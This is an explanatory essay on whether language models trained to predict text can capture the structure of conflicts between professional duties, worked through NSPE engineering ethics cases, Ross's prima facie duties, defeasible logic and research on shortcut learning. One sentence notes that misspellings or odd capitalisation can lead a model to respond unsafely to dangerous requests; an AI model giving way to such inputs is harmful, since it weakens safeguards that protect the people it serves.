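# The gap between structured professional duties and pattern-learning language models

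## What are professional duties, and why might a language model mishandle them?

A professional duty is an obligation that comes with a professional role. Lawyers, doctors and engineers have such duties, and their professions set most of them down in codes of conduct. These duties can conflict. For example, an engineer who has promised to keep a client's secret may learn something that the public needs to know. Codes partly settle which duty takes priority and leave the rest to judgment. Professionals now give some of their work to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it, so it matters whether these models can handle such conflicts as the profession would.

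### An engineer, a client and an unsafe building

In October 1989 the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional body, ruled on a conflict of this sort in case 89-7, *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989). A client planned to sell an occupied 60-year-old apartment building and hired an engineer, "Engineer A", to find out whether the structure was sound. Their agreement made the engineer's report confidential. The client also said the building would be sold "as is", with no repairs.

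Engineer A ran several tests and found the structure sound. During the work, the client confided that the electrical and mechanical systems had defects that violated codes and standards. Engineer A was neither an electrical nor a mechanical engineer, but realised that the defects could injure the occupants and told the client so. Engineer A mentioned this conversation briefly in the report but, because of the confidentiality agreement, told no third party.

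Two duties conflict here. The first canon of NSPE's current *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, revised in 2019, is to "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." Under section III.4, engineers "shall not disclose, without consent, confidential information" about a client's business affairs, and the section has no exception for danger. Another confidentiality clause, II.1.c, has a vague exception, requiring engineers to keep a client's information to themselves "except as authorized or required by law or this Code." Under II.1.a, if engineers' judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate."

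The board concluded that Engineer A had acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities.

### Codes, roles and review boards

A neighbour who heard the same admission from the client would not have been bound by a confidentiality agreement or an engineering code. The neighbour might still have had a moral reason to warn the tenants, but both of Engineer A's conflicting duties came with the job. The philosopher Michael Davis, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998), separates this kind of ethics from ordinary morality and from moral theory. For Davis, professional ethics consists of special standards that govern the members of a group because they are members. It resembles law in that it has a jurisdiction and people have to interpret and apply it. Most engineers never formally promise to follow a code. Davis writes that the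 profession's answer to an engineer who uses this as an excuse is "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

In case 90-5, a later dispute about another dangerous apartment building, NSPE's board gave two reasons why an engineer's role brings extra duties. Engineers understand technical matters better than the public does, and the state licenses them to practise, which the board took to imply a duty to practise in the interest of the state's citizens.

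Different roles carry different duties, even where two codes use the same word, so an answer that is right for an accountant can be wrong for an engineer with much the same facts. Accountants also owe clients confidentiality, but they must take set steps before breaking it. According to *ContextAdapt* (2026), a study of how well language models adapt to different settings, an accountant who suspects that a client is breaking the law must first try to resolve the matter internally and then escalate it internally. The accountant may disclose it to an outside authority only if those channels run out, the matter is serious enough, and disclosure serves the public interest. Under anti-money-laundering rules, by contrast, a suspicious transaction above a threshold triggers a report, with much less room for case-by-case judgment.

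Codes are brief and general, and review boards exist partly to apply them to particular facts. NSPE created its board in 1954, and the board has since issued more than 650 opinions. Its seven members are licensed engineers appointed by the society's president. Engineers, public officials and members of the public submit situations, which the board considers anonymously. According to NSPE, the members weigh the language of the code, the board's own precedents (earlier decisions that serve as reasons for deciding similar cases the same way) and their practical experience. Each published opinion gives the facts, the relevant clauses, a discussion and a conclusion, and occasionally a dissent. The opinions are educational. State licensing boards set the binding rules and hear complaints against individual engineers.

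The opinion in case 89-7 shows this method. The board started from section III.4 and conceded that its drafters could have written exceptions but had not. But the board thought nobody should read one section of the code "in a vacuum", and II.1.c releases an engineer from confidentiality where the law or the code requires disclosure. The board admitted that its three earlier opinions on II.1.c had left unclear which provisions of the code have that effect, so it turned to case 84-5, where the facts were rather different. An engineer had advised a client to pay for a full-time representative on a potentially dangerous construction site, the client had refused because of the cost, and the engineer had continued anyway. The board had found that unethical, and it reasoned that Engineer A had likewise gone along with a client at the public's risk. It put the duty to protect the public ahead of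 confidentiality because the first canon calls that duty "paramount".

Invoking the public interest does not always justify breaking confidentiality, because there may be no danger to the public. In case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer, found only minor defects, and sent a copy of the report to the real estate firm handling the sale. The buyer complained of lost bargaining power, and the board sided with the buyer. In case 90-5, by contrast, the owner's attorney cited a pending lawsuit in telling the engineer to keep quiet about structural defects that threatened the tenants' safety. The board held that the engineer should have told both the tenants and the authorities.

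The material also changes over time. NSPE warns in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. Clause numbers can also be reused. In 1989, section II.1.e required engineers who knew of an alleged violation of the code to cooperate with the authorities; today it bans helping people practise engineering unlawfully. The current online copy of NSPE's 1989 opinion *Duty To Report Safety Violations* prints the new clause under the old number. Anyone who builds a program to connect cases with clauses has to catch such mismatches.

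The board has since considered an engineer's use of AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025). The engineer put a client's information into an open-source AI tool to draft a groundwater report, and used a second tool to draft the design documents. The board held that uploading the information without the client's permission breached II.1.c. The designs omitted safety features that local regulations required, and the engineer had given them only a cursory review. The case again involved the clauses on secrecy and public safety, and the board placed both duties on the engineer. It did not have to consider what happens when an engineer describes a conflict of duties to a language model and asks what to do.

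### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. A learning algorithm compares each prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that developers routinely use trillions of tokens. After training on enough engineering documents, a model given the words "Engineers shall hold paramount the" will assign a high probability to "safety" without anyone having programmed in a rule about safety.

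After pre-training leading models to predict text, developers train them further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise outputs that do not. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Much of the recent progress has come from these later stages and from giving models more computing time per question.

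Duties fit awkwardly into this scheme. A computer can check whether code works by running it, but it can't check an answer to case 89-7 that way. A developer could reward a model for reaching the same conclusion as the board, and the more than 650 opinions would provide some training material. But a model can reach the board's conclusion for a reason that has little to do with the board's.

### Pattern completion, shortcuts and symbolic knowledge

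Pattern completion means answering by continuing text the way similar text usually continued in training. It often gives the right answer. Most discussions of a hidden danger to tenants probably end with a recommendation to report it, so a model that follows the usual ending will agree with the board about Engineer A.

A model can go wrong when it has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that usually predicts the right answer in training but isn't the reason the answer is right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples, mainly from image recognition. One network recognised cows on grass but failed when they appeared elsewhere, because it had relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from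 a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Tests that draw on the same kind of data as the training don't reveal either fault. Detecting them requires test cases that change the cue but keep what matters, or keep the cue but change what matters.

For the running case, a plausible shortcut would be "if the text mentions a danger to occupants, advise disclosure". That rule gives the board's answer in 89-7 and 90-5, and it does not advise disclosure in 82-2, where there was no danger. A model using it would be right in all three cases and would look competent. Suppose, though, that the client had repaired the wiring before Engineer A wrote the report, but the text still described the old defects at length. The rule would still advise disclosure, even though the reason for telling the authorities had largely gone.

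Symbolic knowledge, the usual contrast, consists of explicit symbols for things such as a client, a secret or a danger, and rules for combining them. Logic and grammar are the standard examples. Symbolic knowledge is attractive because it is compositional. The parts of a case and the way they combine determine the answer, so a new combination of familiar parts has a definite answer too. Griffiths and colleagues give the example that someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and it would be strange to meet someone who understood only one. A symbolic version of the engineering code would have separate entries for whether the client consented, whether people were in danger and whether someone had already dealt with the danger. Changing one entry would change the result only where a rule made it relevant.

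### A hypothesis in two parts

The following sections examine a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that conflicts between professional duties have a structure, in which rules, exceptions and precedents determine which duty takes priority based on identifiable features of the case. The second is that the patterns a language model learns from text may not capture that structure, even when its answers are fluent and usually right.

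"Symbolic-structural gap" is a description of this hypothesis drawn from several literatures, not an established term. The nearest established term is "compositionality gap". Press and colleagues documented this gap in 2022 in models of the GPT-3 family, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of examples in which a model answers two linked questions correctly but fails when it has to combine them. For example, a model may correctly say who wrote a book and when that person was born, yet get the birth year wrong when the question mentions only the book. The 2025 paper found the same failure in newer models, though its main results come from a small one. The definition doesn't cover duties, exceptions or one rule defeating another, so the result supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

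People dispute both parts. Critics of the first can cite the board itself, which called the pull between safety and confidentiality "a natural tension which exists within the Code" and conceded in 89-7 that it could not tell from its own precedents when the exception in II.1.c applied. On this view, the seven engineers reached their answer from experience and used the clauses mainly as a vocabulary for defending it. But the board gave reasons that others could use, and a later board used them in NSPE's *Duty To Report Violation*, where it discussed 89-7 as a precedent in a case about an anonymous complaint. The duties evidently have some structure, but how much of each decision it determines is much less clear.

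*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) defends a strong version of the second part. Zhang argues that language models are "pattern completion engines" whose design prevents them from following rules reliably. In one of his examples, Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet correctly explained how to compare decimals when asked. The professional equivalent would be a model that recites the "paramount" clause perfectly and advises Engineer A to stay silent. But Zhang studied models without tools or explicit reasoning aids and only supposed that reasoning models would share the defect, so his paper is weak support for a claim about the systems of late 2026.

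Griffiths and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They point out that models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, and that people, too, let background beliefs distort their judgments of logical validity. They still see a gap between networks and people in compositional behaviour, but describe it as "smaller than ever before". Small changes to an input, such as misspellings or odd capitalisation, can still lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

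A mathematical result has since made the strong version very hard to defend. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. A system built around a language model can therefore carry out long chains of exact reasoning, at least where such a checker exists.

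A weaker version of the second part could still be true. Even if a model can reason through a conflict of duties, it may fall back on a habit from training when the conflict appears in ordinary prose. One such habit may be protecting private information. In *TenetBench* (2026), a test based on professional codes in Russian, models complied far more often with confidentiality clauses than with other clauses. In Engineer A's case, that habit would favour confidentiality, the duty that was overridden.

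## What structure does a decision between conflicting duties have?

In case 89-7 the board accepted that Engineer A owed the client secrecy and still concluded that Engineer A should have broken it. W. D. Ross gave the standard philosophical account of duties that are binding but can be overridden, and logicians have built formal systems that work in much the same way. Using both, we can see which parts of the board's decision follow from rules and which do not.

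### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, called these duties "prima facie". An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a person's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. The "duty proper" is what the person ought to do with everything taken into account. In Ross's example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Preventing the accident is the duty proper, but the promise keeps some force, so the person should feel compunction about breaking it and make it up to the friend somehow.

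Ross compared this with gravity. Each mass that attracts a body tends to move it in a certain direction, but the body's path depends on all the forces together. Similarly, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but whether the act is right depends on its whole nature. However, Ross found no rule for adding duties like the one physics has for adding forces. For Ross, the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he saw "no general rules" for estimating how stringent each duty is. He said only that promises, reparation for wrongs and the return of favours carry a great deal of weight.

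In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross would keep the promise. He thought a much greater difference could justify breaking it, but didn't say how much greater. He compared the final judgment to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and faults.

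According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the political philosopher John Rawls thought a theory like this was only "half a conception". He argued that rational discussion ends without some account of how to weigh the principles. Rawls ranked his own two principles strictly, so that basic rights come before the fair distribution of benefits, whatever the amounts. The entry replies on Ross's behalf that such a ranking forbids even a trivial violation of rights that would bring a massive benefit to the worst off.

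A profession can follow Rawls by ranking its duties, and NSPE's word "paramount" seems to express such a ranking. The same objection then applies, because a strict ranking would require an engineer to break a client's confidence over the slightest danger to anyone.

### Rules that can lose

The formal counterpart of a prima facie duty is a defeasible rule, which holds unless an exception or a stronger consideration defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that the premises in such reasoning support a conclusion only tentatively, so further information can defeat it. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

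In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty used a logic of this sort to explain what reasons are. A default is a rule of the form "if X, then normally Y", and on Horty's account X is a reason for Y when such a default is in force. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his later book of the same name discusses a well-known example. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally aren't. If neither default has priority, the two support rival sets of conclusions. If the Quaker default has priority, only the set in which Nixon is a pacifist remains.

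Horty's theory also covers two complications that matter for professional codes. First, people sometimes have to use defeasible reasoning to work out the ranking itself. Second, one consideration can defeat another without outweighing it, by undercutting it, which means removing its force as a reason. If the client lets Engineer A speak freely, that consent undercuts the duty of confidentiality. On the most natural reading, a danger to the tenants outweighs the duty, which still counts as a reason.

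Guido Governatori and colleagues developed defeasible deontic logic, which applies this machinery to what people must and may do. To show that someone has an obligation, a reasoner must find a rule that imposes it and check that the rule's conditions hold. For each contrary rule whose conditions also hold, the reasoner must then find a stronger rule that beats it. If two such rules conflict and nothing ranks one above the other, the logic therefore yields neither duty.

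An obligation is something a person must do, and a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. A permission leaves the person free to act or not. EZ-pdh's training course *Ethics for Professional Engineers* describes case 82-5, in which the NSPE board relied on the difference between obligation and permission. An engineer at a defence company had reported subcontractors' excessive costs and delays, and the employer had rejected the reports. The public was in no danger, so the board found no duty to take the matter further, but it recognised an "ethical right" to do so as a matter of personal conscience. An exception stops a rule from applying, as consent does for confidentiality, while a priority determines which of two applicable rules prevails.

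A contrary-to-duty obligation is what a person must do after breaching another duty. Section III.1.a of the NSPE code requires engineers to acknowledge their errors, which they can do only once they have made some. Ross's duty of reparation is another example, because it rests on a previous wrongful act. (The person who missed an appointment to prevent an accident also owes the friend something, but did nothing wrong.)

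Older deontic logics handle these obligations badly because they treat an obligation as whatever happens in every ideal world. In an ideal world Engineer A reported the defects, so these logics can't specify what Engineer A should do after staying silent until the building was sold. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo instead write such duties as a chain, in which each later duty takes effect only if the person has broken the one before. A chain for this case might require Engineer A to notify the authorities before the sale and, failing that, to notify both them and the new owner immediately.

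### The apartment building, one fact at a time

The clauses in case 89-7 fit this form. With their conditions shortened, they come to two rules and a ranking:

- Confidentiality (III.4 and II.1.c): if an engineer learned something through work for a client, and the client has not consented to disclosure, the engineer must not disclose it.
- Safety (II.1.a): if a defect could injure people, nobody has repaired it, and the client has refused to act on the engineer's warning, the engineer must notify the authorities.
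- Priority: where both rules apply, safety prevails.

The table adds facts one at a time. The first two rows follow the real case. The third simplifies it by treating the client's earlier decision not to make repairs as a refusal to act on Engineer A's warning. The other rows are invented.

| Fact added | Rules that now apply | What Engineer A must do about outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The client mentions the defects during the job | Confidentiality | Keep silent |
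| The defects could injure the occupants | Confidentiality | Keep silent |
| The client, once warned, refuses to repair them | Both, and safety prevails | Notify the authorities |
| A contractor repairs them anyway | Confidentiality | Keep silent |
| The client consents to disclosure | Neither | Nothing: disclosure is optional |
| The repair fails and the client again refuses to act | Safety | Notify the authorities |

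The verdict changes in the third row and changes back in the fourth, each time because a new fact makes a condition of some rule true or false. The building's age is in the board's account of the facts but appears in neither rule, so changing it alone would not change the verdict.

This makes such a rule set compositional, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each combination of facts. Suppose a file on each case records ten yes-or-no facts. The rules use five of them: whether the engineer learned of the defect through the job, whether the client has consented, whether the defect could injure people, whether the client has refused to act and whether somebody has repaired the defect. The other five might be whether the building is over 50 years old, whether the sale is "as is", whether the engineer works for a fixed fee, whether a lawyer did the hiring and whether the report is late. Ten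 yes-or-no facts can combine in 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, ways.

The safety rule applies only when three questions have particular answers, which happens in one case in eight, or 128. The confidentiality rule requires particular answers to two questions, so it decides a quarter of the remaining 896 cases, or 224. In the other 672, neither rule applies and the engineer is free to choose. Two rules and a ranking therefore settle every case, including ones nobody has met before. Someone who memorised 1,000 of the verdicts without working out the rules would have no principled way to decide the last 24.

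The totals depend on choices that the code leaves open. The rules above treat both duties as in force, with one stronger than the other. The opinion in NSPE's case 89-7 also used the exception in II.1.c, under which a duty to disclose fully releases the engineer from confidentiality. Engineer A must report to the authorities on either reading, but the readings differ on what Engineer A still owes the client. If confidentiality is outweighed but remains in force, as Ross thinks a broken promise does, Engineer A should perhaps warn the client first and disclose only the dangerous defects. The client has no such claim if the exception has removed the duty of confidentiality.

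The board also had to infer how the duties ranked. The code lists both public safety and acting as a client's faithful agent as canons, and only the word "paramount" places safety higher. In 1989, section II.1.a also made protecting the public an engineer's "primary obligation", but NSPE has since removed that phrase.

### A bridge, a death and a different verdict

The board reached the opposite verdict in case 97-13, NSPE's *Duty To Report Unrelated Information Observed During Rendering Of Services*. A public agency was preparing to overhaul a bridge, and the firm in charge hired a civil engineer only to inspect the pavement for damage. Three months before the work was due to start, a police officer had lost control of a patrol car on the bridge, gone through the wall into the river, and died. During the inspection, the engineer noticed what looked like an older defect in the wall near the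 crash site and suspected that it had contributed to the crash.

The engineer told the firm about the observation, and the firm told the agency. The agency asked the engineer, through the firm, to leave it out of the final report. The engineer agreed, kept it in the field notes and told no other authority. The board found all of this ethical.

The board compared the case with 89-7 at some length. Here nobody had confided anything to the engineer, so neither the firm nor the agency could really expect confidentiality, and there was no confidentiality agreement. Somebody had already died, whereas the harm in the apartment building was still in the future. These three differences favour reporting. The fourth counts against it, because the apartment owner had admitted serious violations, while the defect in the bridge wall was "speculation and surmise". The board said the case had to depend on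 this fourth difference.

Counting considerations would give the wrong answer in this case, because one difference outweighed three. The structure of the rules suggests why. The agreement and the client's expectations affect how strong the duty of confidentiality is, while the presence of a known danger affects whether the duty to notify arises at all. If the duty to notify does not arise, it doesn't matter how weak the duty of confidentiality is.

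The importance of the engineers' expertise also depended on other facts. The board noted that there was no evidence that the bridge inspector was an expert in structures. Engineer A was not an expert in electrical or mechanical systems either, but that was no excuse, because the client's admission had established the violations. A rule can express this by counting a danger as established if the client admits it or a competent engineer finds it.

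The opinion also contains evidence for a looser reading. The board looked at the facts "in their totality", praised the engineer for "properly balancing" the two obligations, and worried that going to another authority could damage the reputations of the firm and the agency. If safety strictly outranks loyalty to a client, there should be nothing to balance. The board may have kept the ranking strict and set a demanding test for what counts as a danger, or it may have weighed a small chance of serious harm against a likely harm to reputations. Its remark about what the case depended on fits the strict ranking somewhat better, but the text doesn't settle which approach the board took.

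The two cases are also hard to compare cleanly because so many facts changed at once. For instance, the agency responsible for the bridge already knew about the defect, which may have mattered more than the board acknowledged. The verdict held only if the agency took corrective action "within a relatively short period of time". Otherwise, the engineer would have to consider alternatives.

### Other professions, other exceptions

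A rule set that fits engineers will not fit lawyers. *ContextAdapt* uses 24 professional and regulatory documents to tabulate how confidentiality and two other values work in four fields. The exceptions to confidentiality differ from field to field in what triggers them and in what the professional has to do first.

| Field | What can justify disclosure | Limits and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Reasonably certain death or serious injury; a crime or fraud that uses the lawyer's services; the lawyer's own defence in proceedings; client consent | Only information that is absolutely indispensable |
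| Accountancy | Suspected law-breaking that is serious enough, where disclosure is in the public interest | Try to resolve it internally, then escalate internally, then go outside |
| Medicine | A foreseeable risk of serious harm to an identifiable person; a legal requirement; patient consent | Disclose the minimum, and try to talk to the patient first |
| National security | Criminal or unlawful conduct | Go through a line manager and then a nominated officer |

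If Engineer A had been the client's lawyer, the answer might well have been to stay silent. The American Bar Association's model rules say that a lawyer "may" disclose a danger when injury is "reasonably certain", and defects that "could" injure someone may not meet that test. The engineer, by contrast, has an obligation to disclose. In Case 90-5, an attorney told the engineer to keep quiet, but the NSPE board held that the engineer had a responsibility to reveal the danger, not just a right. In a later opinion, the board approved of an engineer warning new clients at the first meeting that he would report any danger he discovered. NSPE pointed out that the law does not protect confidences between engineer and client as it does between attorney and client.

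The accountant's exception includes an order of steps, which the two-rule version of the engineering code lacks. Whether an accountant may go to an outside authority depends on what the accountant has already tried, so a program would need a record of past actions as well as the facts of the suspected offence. The triggers also differ in kind, since whether conduct is criminal is a yes-or-no test and whether it is "serious enough" is a matter of degree.

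The table is a simplification. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compiled it without having professionals check it, and it merges codes from several countries. They also tested each value separately, so the table does not cover conflicts between values, such as when a lawyer's duty of candour to the court conflicts with the duty to keep a client's secret.

### Do facts always count the same way?

So far, each fact has had a fixed role. Danger counts in favour of reporting, and a client's confidence counts against it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral reasons are fixed in this way. In one of his examples, someone borrows a book from a friend, which would normally be a reason to return it to that friend, but then discovers that the friend had stolen it from a library. Dancy thinks the borrowing is now no reason to give the book back to the friend.

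Dancy concludes that particularism is true. A Harvard course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), defines particularism as the view that there are no substantial, finite and exceptionless moral principles. The handout identifies the crux of his argument as the claim that one fact can fully explain a second fact in one case, yet be present in another case where the second is absent. If he is right, no finite list of rules, however carefully written, could capture what professionals ought to do.

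In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) separates two claims that particularists conflate. The first is that no finite account can specify when a feature of a case gives a reason for or against an act. The second is that no finite account can specify how the reasons combine into a verdict. Ross would have accepted the second claim but rejected the first, since he held that breaking a promise always counts against an act. Berker argues that particularists who hold both claims are left with no clear notion of what a reason is.

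McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, raise a related objection: if anything can be a reason in a suitable context, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and the colour of a shoelace. Some particularists reply that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour isn't. McKeever and Ridge argue that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or fail to rescue particularism.

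Horty's reply bears most directly on professional codes, because it accepts Dancy's examples. Suppose one default is to return borrowed things to the lender, and another rule excludes that default when the lender stole the thing. Having borrowed the thing is then a reason to return it in one case but not in the other, as Dancy says, yet the same two rules govern both cases. So a fact's role can vary between cases even under a finite set of rules. To rule out such a set, Dancy must also claim that the exceptions never run out.

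That is plausible enough for everyday morality, but a code is finite at any given time, though the board may find a new exception in the next case. Some facts in the cases do have more than one role. The client's admission in 89-7 strengthened the case for silence because it was made in confidence, and strengthened the case for reporting because it established the violations. Two rules that share a condition can represent this.

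In an influential 1990 article, Henry Richardson objected to the idea that people resolve conflicts between duties by weighing them. He proposed that they specify their duties instead, adding detail about when, how and to whom each duty applies until it no longer conflicts with the others. "Keep clients' secrets" might become "keep clients' secrets, except about dangers that the client refuses to fix". Engineer A then has only one duty to follow and nothing to weigh. Richardson judges a specification by whether it makes the whole set of norms more coherent.

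Critics reply that specification still requires weighing, but earlier, when someone decides which exceptions to write. The obvious reason to write an exception for dangers and not, say, for defects that lower a building's value is that lives matter more than money. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the standard textbook of biomedical ethics, accept specification but think people also need to balance duties against each other.

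Ross faced a version of this problem. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock, but Peter then contracts an illness that means he can never play again. Ross said that a common-sense interpretation of the promise makes it void, which is effectively specification, though he did not call it that. His utilitarian critics argued that the good the promise would do is what guides this interpretation.

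The choice between specifying and ranking matters less to programmers than to philosophers. If a programmer deletes the priority from the rules for Engineer A and adds "unless the safety rule applies" to the confidentiality rule, all 1,024 verdicts stay the same. But adding a new duty later can take just one more line with a ranking, while specifying may require an exception in every rule that the duty could defeat.

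A more basic objection is that professional ethics doesn't consist of rules. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, call it "discursive". On their view, it comes from each profession's debates, varies within the profession, changes over time, and tends to take a narrative form. The board's opinions partly support this view. In much of 97-13, the board retold 89-7 and asked what was different. But it went beyond narrative when it picked out one difference as decisive and gave a reason that would apply to other engineers.

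### Combining, applying and weighing

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three tasks as a single act of judgment: combining the clauses, weighing duties that the code has not ranked, and judging whether a vague clause applies to the facts.

Once someone has answered the yes-or-no questions, the next task is to combine the answers. If there is a danger, the client has refused to act, and safety ranks above confidentiality, then Engineer A must notify the authorities. This task is compositional. Even a particularist can accept that, because the profession has stipulated rules, whether or not morality contains any.

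Weighing arises when two duties apply and the code gives neither priority. For example, Section III.2 of NSPE's code requires engineers to strive to serve the public interest, but does not rank this duty against confidentiality where safety is not at issue. The code also gives no priority when a clause conflicts with general morality, which many of the writers Asscher and Musolesi survey place above any professional code. Whether weighing is compositional depends on whether duties have steady weights, which is disputed. If they do, past verdicts constrain new ones. When a certain public cost does not justify breaking a confidence, a smaller cost in otherwise identical circumstances does not either. That inference fails if the weights shift with context in ways that no finite account can describe. The board can also avoid weighing, as it did in case 82-5, on the defence contractor's costs,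 when it left the choice to the engineer's conscience.

The board had more trouble applying a clause than with either of these. Section II.1.a applies when a client overrules an engineer's judgment. In 89-7 the client had announced that there would be no repairs, and there is no record of a reply to Engineer A's warning. It is debatable whether that counts as overruling, and whether an opinion on wiring from someone who was not an electrical engineer counts as professional judgment. The board applied the clause without discussing either point. In 97-13 the decisive question was whether a suspicion based on a visual inspection was enough.

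Further rules can help with such questions, but they contain vague words too. Under a rule that a danger is established when a competent engineer finds it, someone must still decide who is competent. A handful of opinions is too few to show how often applying the rules to the facts decides a case, but in these two cases it mattered more than the logic did. Even an exact derivation from the clauses would have depended on someone first judging that the client had overruled Engineer A, or that the bridge inspector had only a suspicion.

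## Why might a model trained to predict text miss that structure?

A language model could in principle learn the two rules and the ranking behind case 89-7 from examples. But training only pushes a model towards whatever predicts the text, and a much cruder rule can predict most of it.

### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 invented cases in which a client tells an engineer something in confidence. In 950 of them, the engineer should stay silent. In the other 50, the client refuses to fix a danger and the engineer should report it. The rule "confidential, so stay silent" gives the right answer in 950 cases and will score about 95% on new cases from the same source, which might satisfy the developer. But it fails in all the exceptions, the only cases where the duty to keep a confidence conflicts with the duty to report a danger.

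The way training penalises errors favours this rule. The usual penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, a model that starts at even odds has a penalty of 1 per case. If it learns only to give silence a probability of 95% every time, its average penalty falls to −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29, a 71% reduction before it has learned anything about danger. Further training can reduce the rest, but the model can do this by memorising the 50 exceptions. It would then get every training case right and still fail on new exceptions.

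Geirhos and colleagues gave two reasons why neural networks tend to settle on such rules. The standard penalty encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the standard training algorithm is biased towards simple functions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the researchers cared about shape rather than position, so adding more pictures with the same layout wouldn't have helped.

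Suppose there are 100 pairs of nearly identical cases, all mentioning a confidential admission about dangerous wiring. In one version the client refuses to repair the wiring, so the engineer should report it, while in the other a contractor has already repaired it, so the engineer should stay silent. A rule that depends only on what the two versions share must give both the same answer, so it gets exactly one case in each pair right. The table compares three rules, assuming that 30 of the 950 cases that call for silence also mention a repaired danger.

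| Rule | Score on 1,000 similar cases | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential, so stay silent | 95% | 0% |
| Danger mentioned, so report it | 97% | 0% |
| The two rules and the ranking from case 89-7 | 100% | 100% |

The rule about danger scores almost as well as the real rules on the ordinary test. Random guessing would get both answers right in a quarter of the pairs, so a score of zero suggests that the model is following a consistent but wrong rule.

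Developers can also train on such pairs. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, a 2026 paper, describes doing this with logic problems in which a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from some rules. In the original problems, the number of rules correlated with the answer (0.277), so a model could beat chance by counting the rules. After the researchers added near-identical problems with different answers, the correlation fell to 0.019. They warn that a model might still find more complicated cues.

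### Shortcuts in recent language models

The network that sorted stars from moons was tiny, but much larger language models also use shortcuts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models' answers often contradicted their own figures for the rivers' lengths. Their choices depended heavily on how well known each river was, which one the question mentioned first, and which words each name tends to appear with. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), a simple formula based only on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their figures more when the figures were more reliable. Models of every size used their figures more when asked to write out their reasoning.

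By analogy, a model might quote both of Engineer A's duties correctly and then choose the one that engineering documents mention more often. The river results suggest that larger models that write out their reasoning will do this less often.

Written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, however. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models that learned to calculate (a − b) × c in written steps, starting with a − b. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a − b is. The models relied less on the intermediate step in problems that offered this kind of shortcut. Ignoring a − b does no harm when c is 0, but going straight from "confidential" to "stay silent" would sometimes do harm. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove shortcuts either. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), AI agents trained with reinforcement learning learned to use tools in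 response to irrelevant cues.

A model that agrees with NSPE's board about Engineer A may have memorised the board's published opinion. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that models do better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished ones, apparently because they have seen some of the public questions in training.

### Rare combinations

Exceptions are rare, and combinations of them are rarer. If three features each occur in one case in 20, independently of one another, all three occur together in one case in 8,000. NSPE's 650 or so opinions would probably include no such case. A model that had learned a rule for each feature and could combine the rules wouldn't need an example, but a model that relied on similar past cases would have none to use.

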